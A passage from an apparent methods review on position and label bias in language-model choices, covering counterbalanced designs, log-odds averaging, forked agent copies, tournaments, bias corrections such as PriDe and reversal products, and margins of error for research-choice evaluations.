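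Models with larger shifts on reversal tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. The evidence is only suggestive because the 95% interval, based on 19 models, runs from about −0.76 to nearly zero, and several of the models come from the same family. Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted by 20 points but was among the more accurate models, while Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by half as much and was among the least accurate. The correlation also doesn't show that order effects cause the errors, especially since Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders before scoring. Models may instead be both inaccurate and easily swayed because they can't tell which proposal a researcher would prefer.

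The size of a shift also depends on how far a model's probabilities tend to be from 50%. A shift from 52% to 48% changes the choice, even though it is much smaller than a shift from 95% to 70%, which doesn't. A model whose probabilities stay near 50% can therefore have small shifts but many unstable choices, so these figures can't be compared directly with Trehan and Chopra's.

Averaging has a drawback too. If a model gives the preferred proposal 90% in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65% and the answer counts as correct. Under Trehan and Chopra's rule, the same pair would count as an unstable choice. *What Proves You Wrong* puts such pairs in a separate group because, it argues, a reversed verdict marks a comparison the judge can't resolve, and an average would hide this. Averaging makes sense when the aim is the best single prediction, but testing whether a model has a settled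 preference requires keeping the two answers separate.

### Agents that rank their own experiments

Kanke had agents rank experiments they had proposed themselves, whereas in the tests described so far someone else wrote the options and a program could arrange them in any order. Six models each worked from seven recent papers on language processing, once for each paper as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. Of the 84 planned runs, 83 produced proposals. In each run, the agent read a paper, searched the literature and wrote plans for five small experiments. After committing to them, it saw the five titles numbered in the order it had written them. It then forecast the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing.

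A separate model tried to carry out every experiment, whatever its rank. Three auditor models then ranked the five results of each run by research value. The auditors received the results in random order, with no indication of who had proposed each experiment.

The agents ranked the first experiment they wrote highest in 47% of runs, compared with the 20% expected if writing order made no difference. Kanke also gave the paper and the five plans to fresh copies of all six models, without the agent's reasoning. These judges ranked the first experiment written highest in 39% of runs on average.

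The agents' top choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of runs, again against 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because always taking the experiment written first would have done almost as well. The agents' ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

Order bias could explain this pattern. The ranking prompt presented the experiments in a numbered list, and the agents largely ranked them in that order. An agent that favors the top of a list would do the same even if it had no opinion about the experiments.

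The agents may also have written their preferred idea first. Someone asked for five experiments will often begin with the one that seems most promising, so a later ranking will match the writing order without any bias. The auditors' rankings support this explanation. They saw the experiments in random order and still favored the one written first in roughly 35% of runs. Early experiments were also more often obvious follow-ups, which both judges and auditors tended to rank higher. The experiment written first appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, compared with 35% for the fifth.

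So the order of writing is related to the experiments' value, at least as the auditors saw it, and an unbiased agent would also have put the first experiment on top in more than 20% of runs. The increase from about 35% to 47% may be due to order bias, or the agents may have preferred different experiments than the auditors did. The auditors also knew the results, while the agents ranked without them. If the judges read the plans in shuffled order, their 39% suggests a preference for the content. If they read them in the order of writing, it is consistent with both explanations.

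The agents' ranking adds little for someone deciding which experiment to run. If the agents follow the order of the list, the ranking adds no judgment, and if they write their favorite first, it mostly repeats a choice they have already made. However, the study covered only seven papers, so the interval still includes a useful advantage of up to 15 points.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by restoring copies of each agent to the moment before the ranking and showing them the five titles in five different orders, so that each experiment appears once in each position. If the agents wrote their preferred idea first, that experiment should be ranked first about 47% of the time, wherever it is listed. If only list position matters, whichever experiment is listed first should be ranked first 47% of the time, and the one written first should average 20%. A result in between would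 show how much each contributes.

Even if the titles are shuffled, the agents' context still contains the full plans in the order the agents wrote them. Fresh judges could see the complete plans only in shuffled order, but they would lack what the agents learned while searching. If, after the shuffle, the agents still favor the experiment they wrote first and the judges don't, the agents either know something the plans leave out or are still following the order in their context. Kanke has published all 415 experiments with their audited outcomes, so the judges could be tested without rerunning any experiments.

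## Counterbalancing the order and the labels

Counterbalancing presents the same options in several arrangements so that each option appears equally often in each position. An evaluator usually can't stop a model from favoring a position, but this way every option benefits equally. The common designs differ in how many prompts they need per question and in what they leave unbalanced.

| Design | Two options | Three options | Four options | What stays unbalanced |
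|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | 1 | Every single question; the whole set is only roughly even |
| One order and its reversal | 2 | 2 | 2 | With three or more options, each one misses some positions |
| Cyclic rotation | 2 | 3 | 4 | Which option comes right after which |
| Williams square | 2 | 6 | 4 | Combinations of several earlier options |
| All orders | 2 | 6 | 24 | Nothing in the order |

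Asking each question once, with its options in random order, requires no extra trials, but it rarely splits the positions evenly. In a set of 80 pairs, the reference option will come first about 31 to 49 times in 95% of random draws. A program can guarantee an even split by randomly choosing 40 pairs to list it first. The evaluator still won't know how the model would have answered any single question in the other order.

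Asking each pair in both orders, as Trehan and Chopra did with their 80 pairs, shows which choices depend on order. Using the same 160 prompts to ask 160 different pairs once each would usually estimate the overall score more precisely, but it wouldn't show this, and good pairs are harder to get than prompts. With three options, reversing the order no longer balances the positions, because the middle option stays in the middle.

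Cyclic rotation moves each option one place later and the last option to the front, repeating this until every option has appeared in every position. For four options P, Q, R and S, the lists are PQRS, SPQR, RSPQ and QRSP. Q comes directly after P in three of them and never directly before it. If a strong option makes the next one look weak, a strong P will therefore put Q at a disadvantage in three lists, but a strong Q will never have that effect on P.

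There is some evidence that an option's neighbors affect how often it is chosen. Jeong and colleagues placed the wrong answer most similar to the correct one either beside it or away from it. Claude 3 Haiku's selection rate for that wrong answer was 43.6% when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. Its accuracy was 67% in both cases, so these rates must be shares of its errors. Placement therefore mainly affected which wrong answer the model chose. In a research probe with several distractors, this effect would distort any analysis of what the model prefers when it disagrees with the experts.

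A Williams square also balances which option comes directly after which. For four options, one such square is PQSR, QRPS, RSQP and SPRQ. Each option appears once in each position and once directly after each of the others. The square needs no more prompts than rotation. According to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017), this kind of design needs as many orders as there are options if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd. Three options therefore need all six possible orders. *Ptolemy* (2026), in which 12 people compared three software interfaces, assigned two people to each order.

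The saving grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible orders, but a Williams square needs only ten of them. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used one to present ten approaches to psychotherapy to 16 language models, with three runs per order for each of 15 cases. Every model was given the same orders. This precaution is worth copying even in the smallest design, because otherwise two models' scores can differ only because their options were shuffled differently.

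How much a Williams square improves on random shuffling depends on the model. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals listed in one prompt, and repeated this with 200 random orders. They then used the measured position effects to simulate searching for the best of six items. With effects like those of Claude Haiku 4.5, using the square identified the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than using the same number of random orders. With effects like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were nearly even across positions, the square made no detectable difference. The square requires no extra prompts, so even a small gain justifies using it.

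Using all 24 orders of four options would take 1,920 prompts for 80 questions, compared with 320 for a square or a rotation, but it would reveal more of the questions on which order matters. Ok and colleagues point out that the flip rate under rotation is only a lower bound on the flip rate over all orders, because a choice that stays the same in four orders may change in one of the other 20. A sensible compromise is to use four orders for the whole set and all 24 for a small random sample, to estimate how many flips the four orders miss.

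### Crossing labels with positions

All of these designs can keep the labels fixed, so that the first option is always A. In a balanced design this distorts the average little, because every option appears first, labeled A, equally often. However, position bias and label bias can't be separated.

The evaluator can separate the effects of position and letter by rotating the labels independently of the options, so that every option appears with every combination of position and letter. This takes four prompts for two options, nine for three and 16 for four.

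Another method for pairs needs fewer prompts, just two per pair. A program randomly assigns half the pairs to ordinary labels, with A above B, and half to swapped labels, with B above A, and the evaluator asks every pair in both orders. Suppose being listed first adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds of being chosen under ordinary labels and 0.2 under swapped ones. If the effects of position and letter add, position contributes half the sum, 0.5, and the letter A contributes half the difference, 0.3. These are averages over the set and don't measure the effects for any single pair.

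With three options, three prompts are enough to give every option each position once and each letter once, if the options rotate one way and the labels the other. The lists are P, Q, R with the labels A, B, C; then Q, R, P with C, A, B; and then R, P, Q with B, C, A.

Brucks and Toubia (2025) tested a much fuller set of combinations in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Each trio appeared in 32 prompts, covering every combination of two set orders, two label orders, letters or symbols as labels, "closer" or "farther" in the question, and an answer with or without an explanation. GPT-4 chose whichever option came first in 63% of cases, and it chose the label B over C in 74%.

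The two biases also affected each other. GPT-4 chose the first of the two sets 54% of the time when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols such as % and *. The symbols weakened the label bias, but position then had more influence. An evaluator who replaces A and B with unfamiliar labels therefore still has to balance the order. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

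### Averaging rates and averaging log-odds

Once the answers are in, the evaluator has to combine the orders. The earlier formula for the pulls of content, position and letter can be shortened for this. Let *d* be the pull of the content toward option *i*, and let *b* be the combined pull of the first position and its letter. The log-odds of choosing *i* are

*d* + *b* when *i* is first, and *d* − *b* when *i* is second.

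If *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, the log-odds are 1.2 and −0.4, so the model picks *i* 77% of the time when *i* is first and 40% when *i* is second. The mean of the two rates is 58.5%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, which recovers *d* and corresponds to a rate of 60%.

The error is much larger when the order isn't balanced. If *i* comes first in 80% of the questions, the uncorrected rate is about 70%. If it comes first in only 20%, the rate is about 47%, so the model seems to prefer the other option.

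The gap between 58.5% and 60% arises because equal steps in log-odds change a rate less when the rate is already near 0% or 100%. A stronger order effect widens the gap. With *b* = 3 and the same *d*, the model picks *i* 97% of the time in one order and 7% in the other, for a mean of 52%. The mean of the two rates always falls on the correct side of 50%, but it understates the preference, most of all for the models that depend most on order. Which average to report depends on whether the question is how often the model would pick *i* if the options were shuffled, which the mean rate describes, or how often it would pick *i* if position had no effect, which the log-odds average estimates.

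Li and Ding show that the choice can matter when an evaluator compares groups of options, such as steps proposed by people and steps proposed by a model. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality in log-odds, but one group had a much wider spread. Plain averaging of the acceptance rates rated the more varied group higher in 83% of runs with 30 shuffled lists and in 98% with 150, so more data made the error more common. An unbiased method would rate that group higher in half of the runs. An evaluator who only wants to know which group gets more acceptances can still use the plain average, because that is what it measures.

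A rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so one answer per order isn't enough. The evaluator needs repeated answers or probabilities reported by the model, and often a statistical correction.

The term *b* comes from an older literature on contests. In the Bradley–Terry model, every competitor has a strength, and the log-odds that one beats another are the difference between their strengths. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect, such as the advantage of playing at home or having the white pieces in chess. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) writes this effect as a factor *e*^β on the merit of whatever comes first, so β is the same as *b*, and a value of 0.8 multiplies the first option's merit by 2.2. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, adds α/2 for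 the player with white and subtracts it for the player with black, so α is 2*b*, or 1.6 here. Published order effects are therefore comparable only when they use the same convention.

These models normally assume the same order effect for every pair. Glickman suspects that this is wrong for chess, where stronger players may gain more from moving first, although the 11,802 decisive games he examined gave only weak evidence of this. There is clearer reason to doubt the assumption for language models, since Yin and colleagues found that the favored position can change with the quality of the options. Asking each pair in both orders avoids the assumption, because *b* can then be estimated separately for each pair, and averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels it whatever its size. An evaluator who asked each pair only once has to estimate *b* from other pairs.

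Showing options in both orders doesn't remove the order effect from individual answers, so if the effect is strong, adding an order term to a model should still improve its predictions. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) found no such improvement in a study of people who compared images in both orders. The paper credits the balanced presentation, but the more likely explanation is that the order of the images had little effect on these people's choices.

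### One forked copy for each order

People in an experiment remember earlier rounds, so researchers often show each person the options in a different order. With an AI agent in the middle of a project, the evaluator can restore the same state as often as needed and test each order without the agent remembering the others.

1. Write the options and the list of arrangements before the run, or at least before seeing any answer.
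2. Pause the agent at the decision point, before it has stated a preference. Save the whole conversation, the files, the results so far and the remaining budget.
3. Restore one forked copy for each arrangement. Confirm that the copies match by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the saved data that change if anything in the data changes.
4. Add the question to each copy. The wording must be identical, and only the order or the labels may differ.
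5. Record the answer and delete the copy.
6. Repeat each arrangement in several more fresh copies, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
7. Let the original agent continue without ever seeing the question.

A pair with crossed labels has four arrangements, so collecting five answers for each takes 20 copies. If the copies can use tools before they answer, each needs its own working environment, or one copy may read a file that another wrote. Separate environments are practical. Foster and colleagues gave the agent that ran their pilot experiments an exact clone of the research agent's environment, including the same type of processor.

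A copy that has already answered should never get a second question, because its first answer is in the context and can affect the second. Li and Ding found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash went through the 30 proposals in one prompt, it accepted 73.0% of those that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions depended on its previous three. In a probe, the effect could well go the other way. An agent that has just argued for sorting the errors may defend that choice when it sees the reversed list, and the evaluator would then record a stable preference that fresh copies don't have.

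Forking has limits. All the copies share one history, so if the agent discussed one of the steps at length earlier, or listed its ideas in a certain order, every copy starts with the same bias. Some providers also withhold part of a model's reasoning, so a restored copy may lack some of what the original agent had. Finally, 20 copies from one decision point give a precise answer about only that decision, so the evaluator needs more decision points to learn about the agent's judgment in general.

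### Scoring the options one at a time

The evaluator can also avoid a list by having the model score each option separately and then comparing the scores. Baig and colleagues tried this with their research proposals. The model saw one proposal with its motivating question and gave it a score from 1 to 5, to two decimal places. The higher-scoring proposal in each pair counted as the model's choice.

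Scoring proposals separately lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 60% to 58%, and from 48% to 46% with little reasoning. Each drop is about two of the 92 pairs, so the formats may be equally good for this model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single-proposal prompts always included the motivating question, while the side-by-side result averages prompts with and without it. Other models may lose more accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 did particularly badly with single proposals, though many of its errors involved a few proposals that appear in several pairs.

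Separate scoring can also take fewer prompts. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so scoring each proposal once takes about 50 prompts, whereas showing every pair in both orders takes 184. A probe with two options takes two prompts either way.

Scoring options separately is a different task from choosing between them. Two steps in a project can both deserve a 4, and the scores then don't show which should come first. A difference between 3.40 and 3.45 may also be noise, so the evaluator should score each option several times. Each score needs a fresh copy of the model, because scoring the options one after another in the same conversation lets their order affect the scores again. Li and Ding's judges gave each proposal its own verdict, but those verdicts still depended on what came before.

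### Knockout tournaments

When there are many candidates, the evaluator can hold a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each pair goes on to the next round. Fifteen candidates need 14 matches, or 28 prompts if each match runs in both orders. Comparing every candidate with every other in both orders would take 210 prompts.

Foster and colleagues built a tournament of this kind into a research agent. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible changes to a program, and a language model compared them two at a time to decide which one to run. Over 20 tasks, the agent's average normalized score was 0.711 with the tournament and 0.684 with a random pick. Running all 15 changes and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, so the tournament achieved about 40% of that improvement over a random pick. Knockouts can therefore be useful for finding a good candidate, but they are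 less suitable for measuring what a model prefers, for two reasons.

Order effects build up over the rounds. If 16 candidates are equally good, being listed first is worth *b* = 0.8, and the program always lists the candidate with the lower number first, then candidate 1 wins each match 69% of the time and the whole tournament 23% of the time, although its fair share is about 6%. Candidate 16 wins the tournament about 1% of the time. Randomizing the order within each match removes this advantage on average, but in a single tournament some candidates will still be listed first more often than others by chance.

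The result can also depend on the bracket. Suppose a model prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different strength. With three candidates, one sits out the first match, and that candidate always wins the tournament. If R sits out, for example, P beats Q and then loses to R. Even when the model's preferences are consistent, a strong candidate can lose to the favorite in an early round, so the tournament gives little evidence about who deserves second place.

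The evaluator can reduce both problems by running every match in both orders, replaying matches in which the two answers disagree, and repeating the tournament with new brackets. If different brackets produce different winners, it is more accurate to report a group of leading candidates. A tournament isn't worth running with four options or fewer. With four options, a knockout in both orders takes six prompts, while a Williams square takes four.

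### Why an even total can hide unreliable choices

Columbia Business School's press release on Brucks and Toubia's study, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), reports that the models chose the first option 64.29% of the time and that combining varied prompts reduced the bias to 50.01% for ChatGPT. Both figures are in the paper, but they come from different experiments and measure different things.

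The 64.29% is the share of answers in which GPT-4 picked the option listed first in an experiment with single words. Telling the model that the order and labels were random left that share at 64%. The 50.01% comes from the 32-prompt experiment with sets of items. For each trio, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over the 32 prompts and counted how often it was the set they called Set 2. They had put the sets together at random, so an unbiased method should choose Set 2 about half the time. With some individual prompts, the model chose it every time.

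Combining the counterbalanced prompts therefore prevented either set from benefiting from its position or label. But GPT-4 still chose the first option in 63% of the individual answers that went into the vote, so the bias remained in those answers and canceled out only when they were combined.

Brucks and Toubia note that an even total also isn't evidence of good judgment, because tossing a coin would produce one too. They checked accuracy in a further experiment with single words, using a standard measure of word similarity, and found that combining prompts improved it as well. That measure is rough, and no comparable measure exists for research choices. Where a full crossing is too expensive, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

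The difference between the total and a single answer matters most to someone who acts on one choice, such as an engineer who asks a model which experiment to run. In the worked example, the model prefers *i*, but if *i* is listed second, the engineer will get the other option 60% of the time. With *b* = 3, if the model answered once in each order, the two answers would disagree 90% of the time, even though the balanced average favors *i*. A score that separates author alignment, stable divergence and unstable choices therefore gives more information than a balanced average.

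More answers help, but slowly when the preference is weak. With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, ten answers in each order give *i* a majority only about 72% of the time. The rest split about evenly between ties and majorities for the other option. A stable majority can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order with its reversal reduced flips partly because the model chose the same wrong option every time.

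## Measuring and correcting the order effects that remain

Balanced orders give every option the same help from its position, but individual answers can still depend on order. A simple way to look for that dependence is to count how often the model chose each position. If a model ignores order and answers four-option questions in balanced orders, each position receives exactly 25% of its answers. The standard deviation of the actual shares measures how uneven they are. Ok and colleagues proved that it equals the product of two other numbers:

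standard deviation of position shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the orders tested. Positional skew is the standard deviation of the position shares, calculated only on the questions that flipped. Flips are more common when options are close, while skew reflects a preference for certain positions or letters.

### Why stable questions drop out

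When a question with options P, Q, R and S is asked in four rotations, each option appears once in each position. If the model picks the same option every time, good or bad, its answers fall once on each position. If it answers A every time, it picks four different options, and all four answers fall on the first position. Only questions on which the model's choice of option changes between rotations can make the share of answers at each position uneven.

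Let *F* be the flip rate, *K* the number of options, and *g*ᵣ the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on position *r*. The stable questions put 1/*K* of their answers on each position, so the overall share is

*f*ᵣ = (1 − *F*)/*K* + *F g*ᵣ.

Subtracting 1/*K* from both sides gives *f*ᵣ − 1/*K* = *F*(*g*ᵣ − 1/*K*). Each deviation from an even share is *F* times the corresponding deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviation is also *F* times the standard deviation among those questions.

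This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so an evaluator can measure order effects in research choices even when experts dispute the reference option. For the same reason, neither number measures judgment, since a model that always picks the worst option has a flip rate of zero.

The orders have to be balanced. In Trehan and Chopra's pilot, each question appeared in only one order, and the authors' option came first in 54% of presentations, so a model that always agreed with the authors would have chosen A 54% of the time even with no order effect. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orders instead of balanced ones, the standard deviation typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

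### The same total from two different models

These two invented models answer the same four-option questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Position shares, flipping questions | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Position shares, all questions | 37%, 21%, 21%, 21% | 37%, 21%, 21%, 21% |

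For model X, the skew is √((0.30² + 3 × 0.10²)/4), or 0.173. The last row is the same for both models, so counting answers can't distinguish them.

Model X keeps its choice on 60% of the questions when the options are reordered, and on the rest it strongly favors whichever option comes first. Its user should avoid any fixed order and could benefit from correcting for this bias. Model Y keeps its choice on only 20% of the questions, and most of its changes would remain after correcting for its mild position bias. Its user should treat most single answers as undecided, collect many answers in balanced orders, and act only on clear majorities.

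Real models also differ in this way. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same standard deviation but opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. Ok and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained releases, which were trained further to follow instructions. The standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of these comparisons, or 16% when they counted only changes too large to be chance. An evaluator who used only the standard deviation would sometimes conclude that order mattered more when fewer answers depended on it.

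With two options, the skew is the distance between 50% and the first position's share of the flips. If 20 pairs flip and the model picks the first-listed option both times on 15 of them, the skew is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when every flip favors the same position. The flips in *Tampered ML* were usually one-sided, so the skew there was probably high. Skew measured on a small set needs some caution, because 20 flips with no real preference for either position would still produce a skew of about 0.09 on average.

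### Dividing out a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues designed a correction called PriDe, which uses a few questions to estimate a model's bias toward each option letter, then removes that bias from its answers to the remaining questions.

1. Draw a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and ask each one in every rotation. Record the probability of each letter as the next token.
2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations, then convert the averages into probabilities that add up to 1. Every option has stood behind every letter once, so the merits of the options cancel and the letter preference remains.
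3. Average these preferences over the sample to get the estimated prior.
4. Ask each remaining question in one order, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and pick the letter with the largest result.

For 1,000 four-option questions, this takes 1,150 prompts, compared with 4,000 for asking everything in four rotations.

Suppose a model answering the invented probe on medical summaries gives A a probability of 80% when option A is to sort the errors and 60% when option A is to collect summaries. It answers A both times, so its choice changes from sorting to collecting when the order is reversed. The second step gives a prior of 71% for A and 29% for B. Dividing the model's probabilities by this prior and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives sorting 62% in both orders, so the model's choice no longer changes.

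That result relies on a prior estimated from the same question, whereas the fourth step applies an average prior from other questions. If that average is only 58% for A, the model still answers A in both orders. PriDe therefore fails to correct a flip when the model favors one letter unusually strongly on a particular question. Yin and colleagues found that the favored position changes with the quality of the options, which suggests that such differences between questions are common.

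Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend estimating it again when the questions change. In a probe with 80 pairs, a 5% sample is only four pairs, too few for a good estimate. Asking all 80 in both orders is feasible and makes an estimated prior mostly unnecessary. PriDe is more useful to someone who has many questions and can ask each one in only one order.

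### Multiplying an order by its reverse

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, proposed correcting for order by asking every question twice, with the options reversed the second time. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities the model gave each option in the two orders, then takes the option with the largest product. In the example above, sorting gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and collecting gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the evaluator takes sorting. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points over the average of the two orders.

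With two options, the product always gives the same winner as averaging the log-odds. It also combines the only two orders into one answer, so no flips can remain, even if the model itself is no more consistent than before.

Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so adding an option's scores from both orders combines the model's preferences for two mirrored letters. Suppose the letters A to D add 3, 1, −1 and −3 to an option's log score. Each mirrored pair sums to zero, so the preference cancels. If they instead add 1, −1, −1 and 1, the outer options gain 2 and the inner ones lose 2, so a preference for the ends of the list remains. Ok and colleagues confirmed both results by adding preferences of known shape to stored answers. On average, about half of the models' own letter preference, measured by standard deviation, was of the kind that reversal does not cancel.

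### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on their 41 open models, using those of the 12 benchmarks that have at least three options.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that stopped flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that started flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Typical change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
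| Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct answer, in points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong option chosen in every order, in points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly lowered the skew and had little net effect on the number of questions whose answers flipped with option order, while the reversal product cut that number by about a third. The two corrections narrowed the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only the reversal product made model rankings depend less on the order. The reversal product is therefore better for comparing models, and running PriDe first narrows the accuracy gap further with little downside.

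The product also raised the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order, and this share rose more than accuracy did. On about two in five of the questions added to this group, the model had already been wrong in every order, but had not always chosen the same wrong option. Of the flips that the product resolved, 39% ended on a wrong option. In about nine out of ten of these cases, that option was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

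In a research probe, a leaning toward the distractor is itself a finding, and a correction works as intended when it reveals that leaning. But the corrected answer looks equally firm whether the leaning was strong or slight, so an evaluator who uses the product should also publish the flip rate from before the correction. All these results come from questions with known answers and from models that gave a letter without reasoning first, so effect sizes may differ for research choices.

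### When a model gives no token probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, not probabilities. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final letter depends mostly on the reasoning it has just written. In either case, the evaluator can ask the question several times in each order and use each option's share of the answers to estimate its probability. Zheng and colleagues took 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo. With fewer answers, an option may receive none in one order, which makes the product of its shares zero regardless of its share in the other. Adding half an answer to every option's count avoids this.

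Jeong and colleagues instead use a method that also needs only the model's answers. They estimate the model's position preference from prompts without content, then put the correct answer more often in the positions it seldom picks.

Repeated answers also show how much of the flip rate is noise. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are again the probabilities that the model picks sorting when it stands first and second, two answers from the same order disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) or 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). Subtracting the average of these two from the chance of an unstable choice, *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁), leaves

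(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The difference is zero for a model that order doesn't affect. The earlier model, which chose only by position and took the last option 70% of the time, gives different answers 58% of the time when the order is reversed and 42% of the time when it stays the same. This 16-point difference is the square of the 40-point shift in how often the model picks a given option (0.4² = 0.16). A 10-point shift produces a difference of only one point, so small order effects are hard to detect this way.

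The evaluator has to repeat the question in both orders. Suppose the model picks sorting 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other. Answers from different orders then disagree half the time. Repeating only the first order gives a baseline of 18% disagreement between repeats, and so an excess of 32 points. Repeating only the second gives a baseline of 50% and no excess. Averaging the two baselines gives 34%, and so the correct excess of 16 points.

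Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used the same kind of subtraction to study wording. They had models judge whether an agent's actions were safe, and measured noise by running each prompt three times. Rewording the safety policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that noise.

Ok and colleagues made a similar check on three closed models, using exam questions.

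| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna's answers changed more between orders than chance would explain. Its flip rate of 34% still greatly exaggerates the effect of order, because more answers give more chances to disagree. A model that picks the same option 90% of the time in every order disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of answers, but in 34% of sets of four. Disagreement between orders therefore has to be compared with chance disagreement using two answers for each. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends stating the number of repeats for the same reason. In its tests of models as judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.1% to 0.2% of its verdicts when asked again, and Claude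 Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

Subtracting the disagreement that occurs even when the prompt stays the same can also make a noisy model look stable. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had models rate the coherence of summaries under two wordings of the same instruction. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings 62% of the time, compared with 67% when the wording stayed the same. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 67% and 100%. Changing the wording therefore lowered agreement by 5 points for DeepSeek and 33 for Llama, but DeepSeek's agreement was much lower to begin with. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, and the same caution makes sense for option order.

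*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the low setting is itself the subject of the test. At temperature 0, a preference of 51% and one of 99% can produce the same answer. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variation between questions. Asking each question several times reduces noise without this problem, but only up to a point. In another example, compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

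### Margins of error for paired orders

A model that picks the reference option in both orders on 48 of 80 pairs scores 60%. The usual 95% margin for a score *s* on *n* independent questions is 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives about 11 points here. Counting all 160 answers as independent would wrongly shrink the margin to about 8 points.

If the score is instead the share of individual answers that match the reference, the evaluator should average the two answers for each pair and compute the standard error from the 80 averages. Suppose 40 pairs match in both orders, 16 in only one and 24 in neither. The score is again 60%, and the margin is just under 10 points. Asking in the second order adds some information, but far less than 80 new pairs would.

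Comparisons between models can be more precise, because both models answer the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro matched the authors on 54 of Trehan and Chopra's pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 on 44, a difference of 12.5 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −2 to 27 points. Trehan and Chopra's figures on agreement between models imply that both matched on 37 pairs, only Gemini on 17 and only Claude on 7. Using the difference on each pair, as Miller recommends, gives a narrower interval of 1 to 24 points. The evidence is still borderline, since an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.06.

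### Pairs that share a paper or a proposal

Those 80 pairs come from only 19 papers. If a model misreads one paper's results, it may misjudge every pair built from them, so the pairs are not fully independent either. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster and computing the standard error from the clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

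Nobody knows how strongly choices within a paper are correlated in a research probe. With about four pairs per paper, a correlation of 0.2 would increase the margin of error on a score of 60% from 11 points to 14. If all pairs from a paper came out the same way, the probe would have only 19 independent observations and a margin of 22 points. With few clusters, the multiplier should also be larger than 1.96. *OSCAR* (2026), which analyzes 7,114 reversed comparisons from 987 questions, clusters by question and takes the multiplier from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 19 papers the multiplier is 2.10, which increases the 14-point margin to 15.

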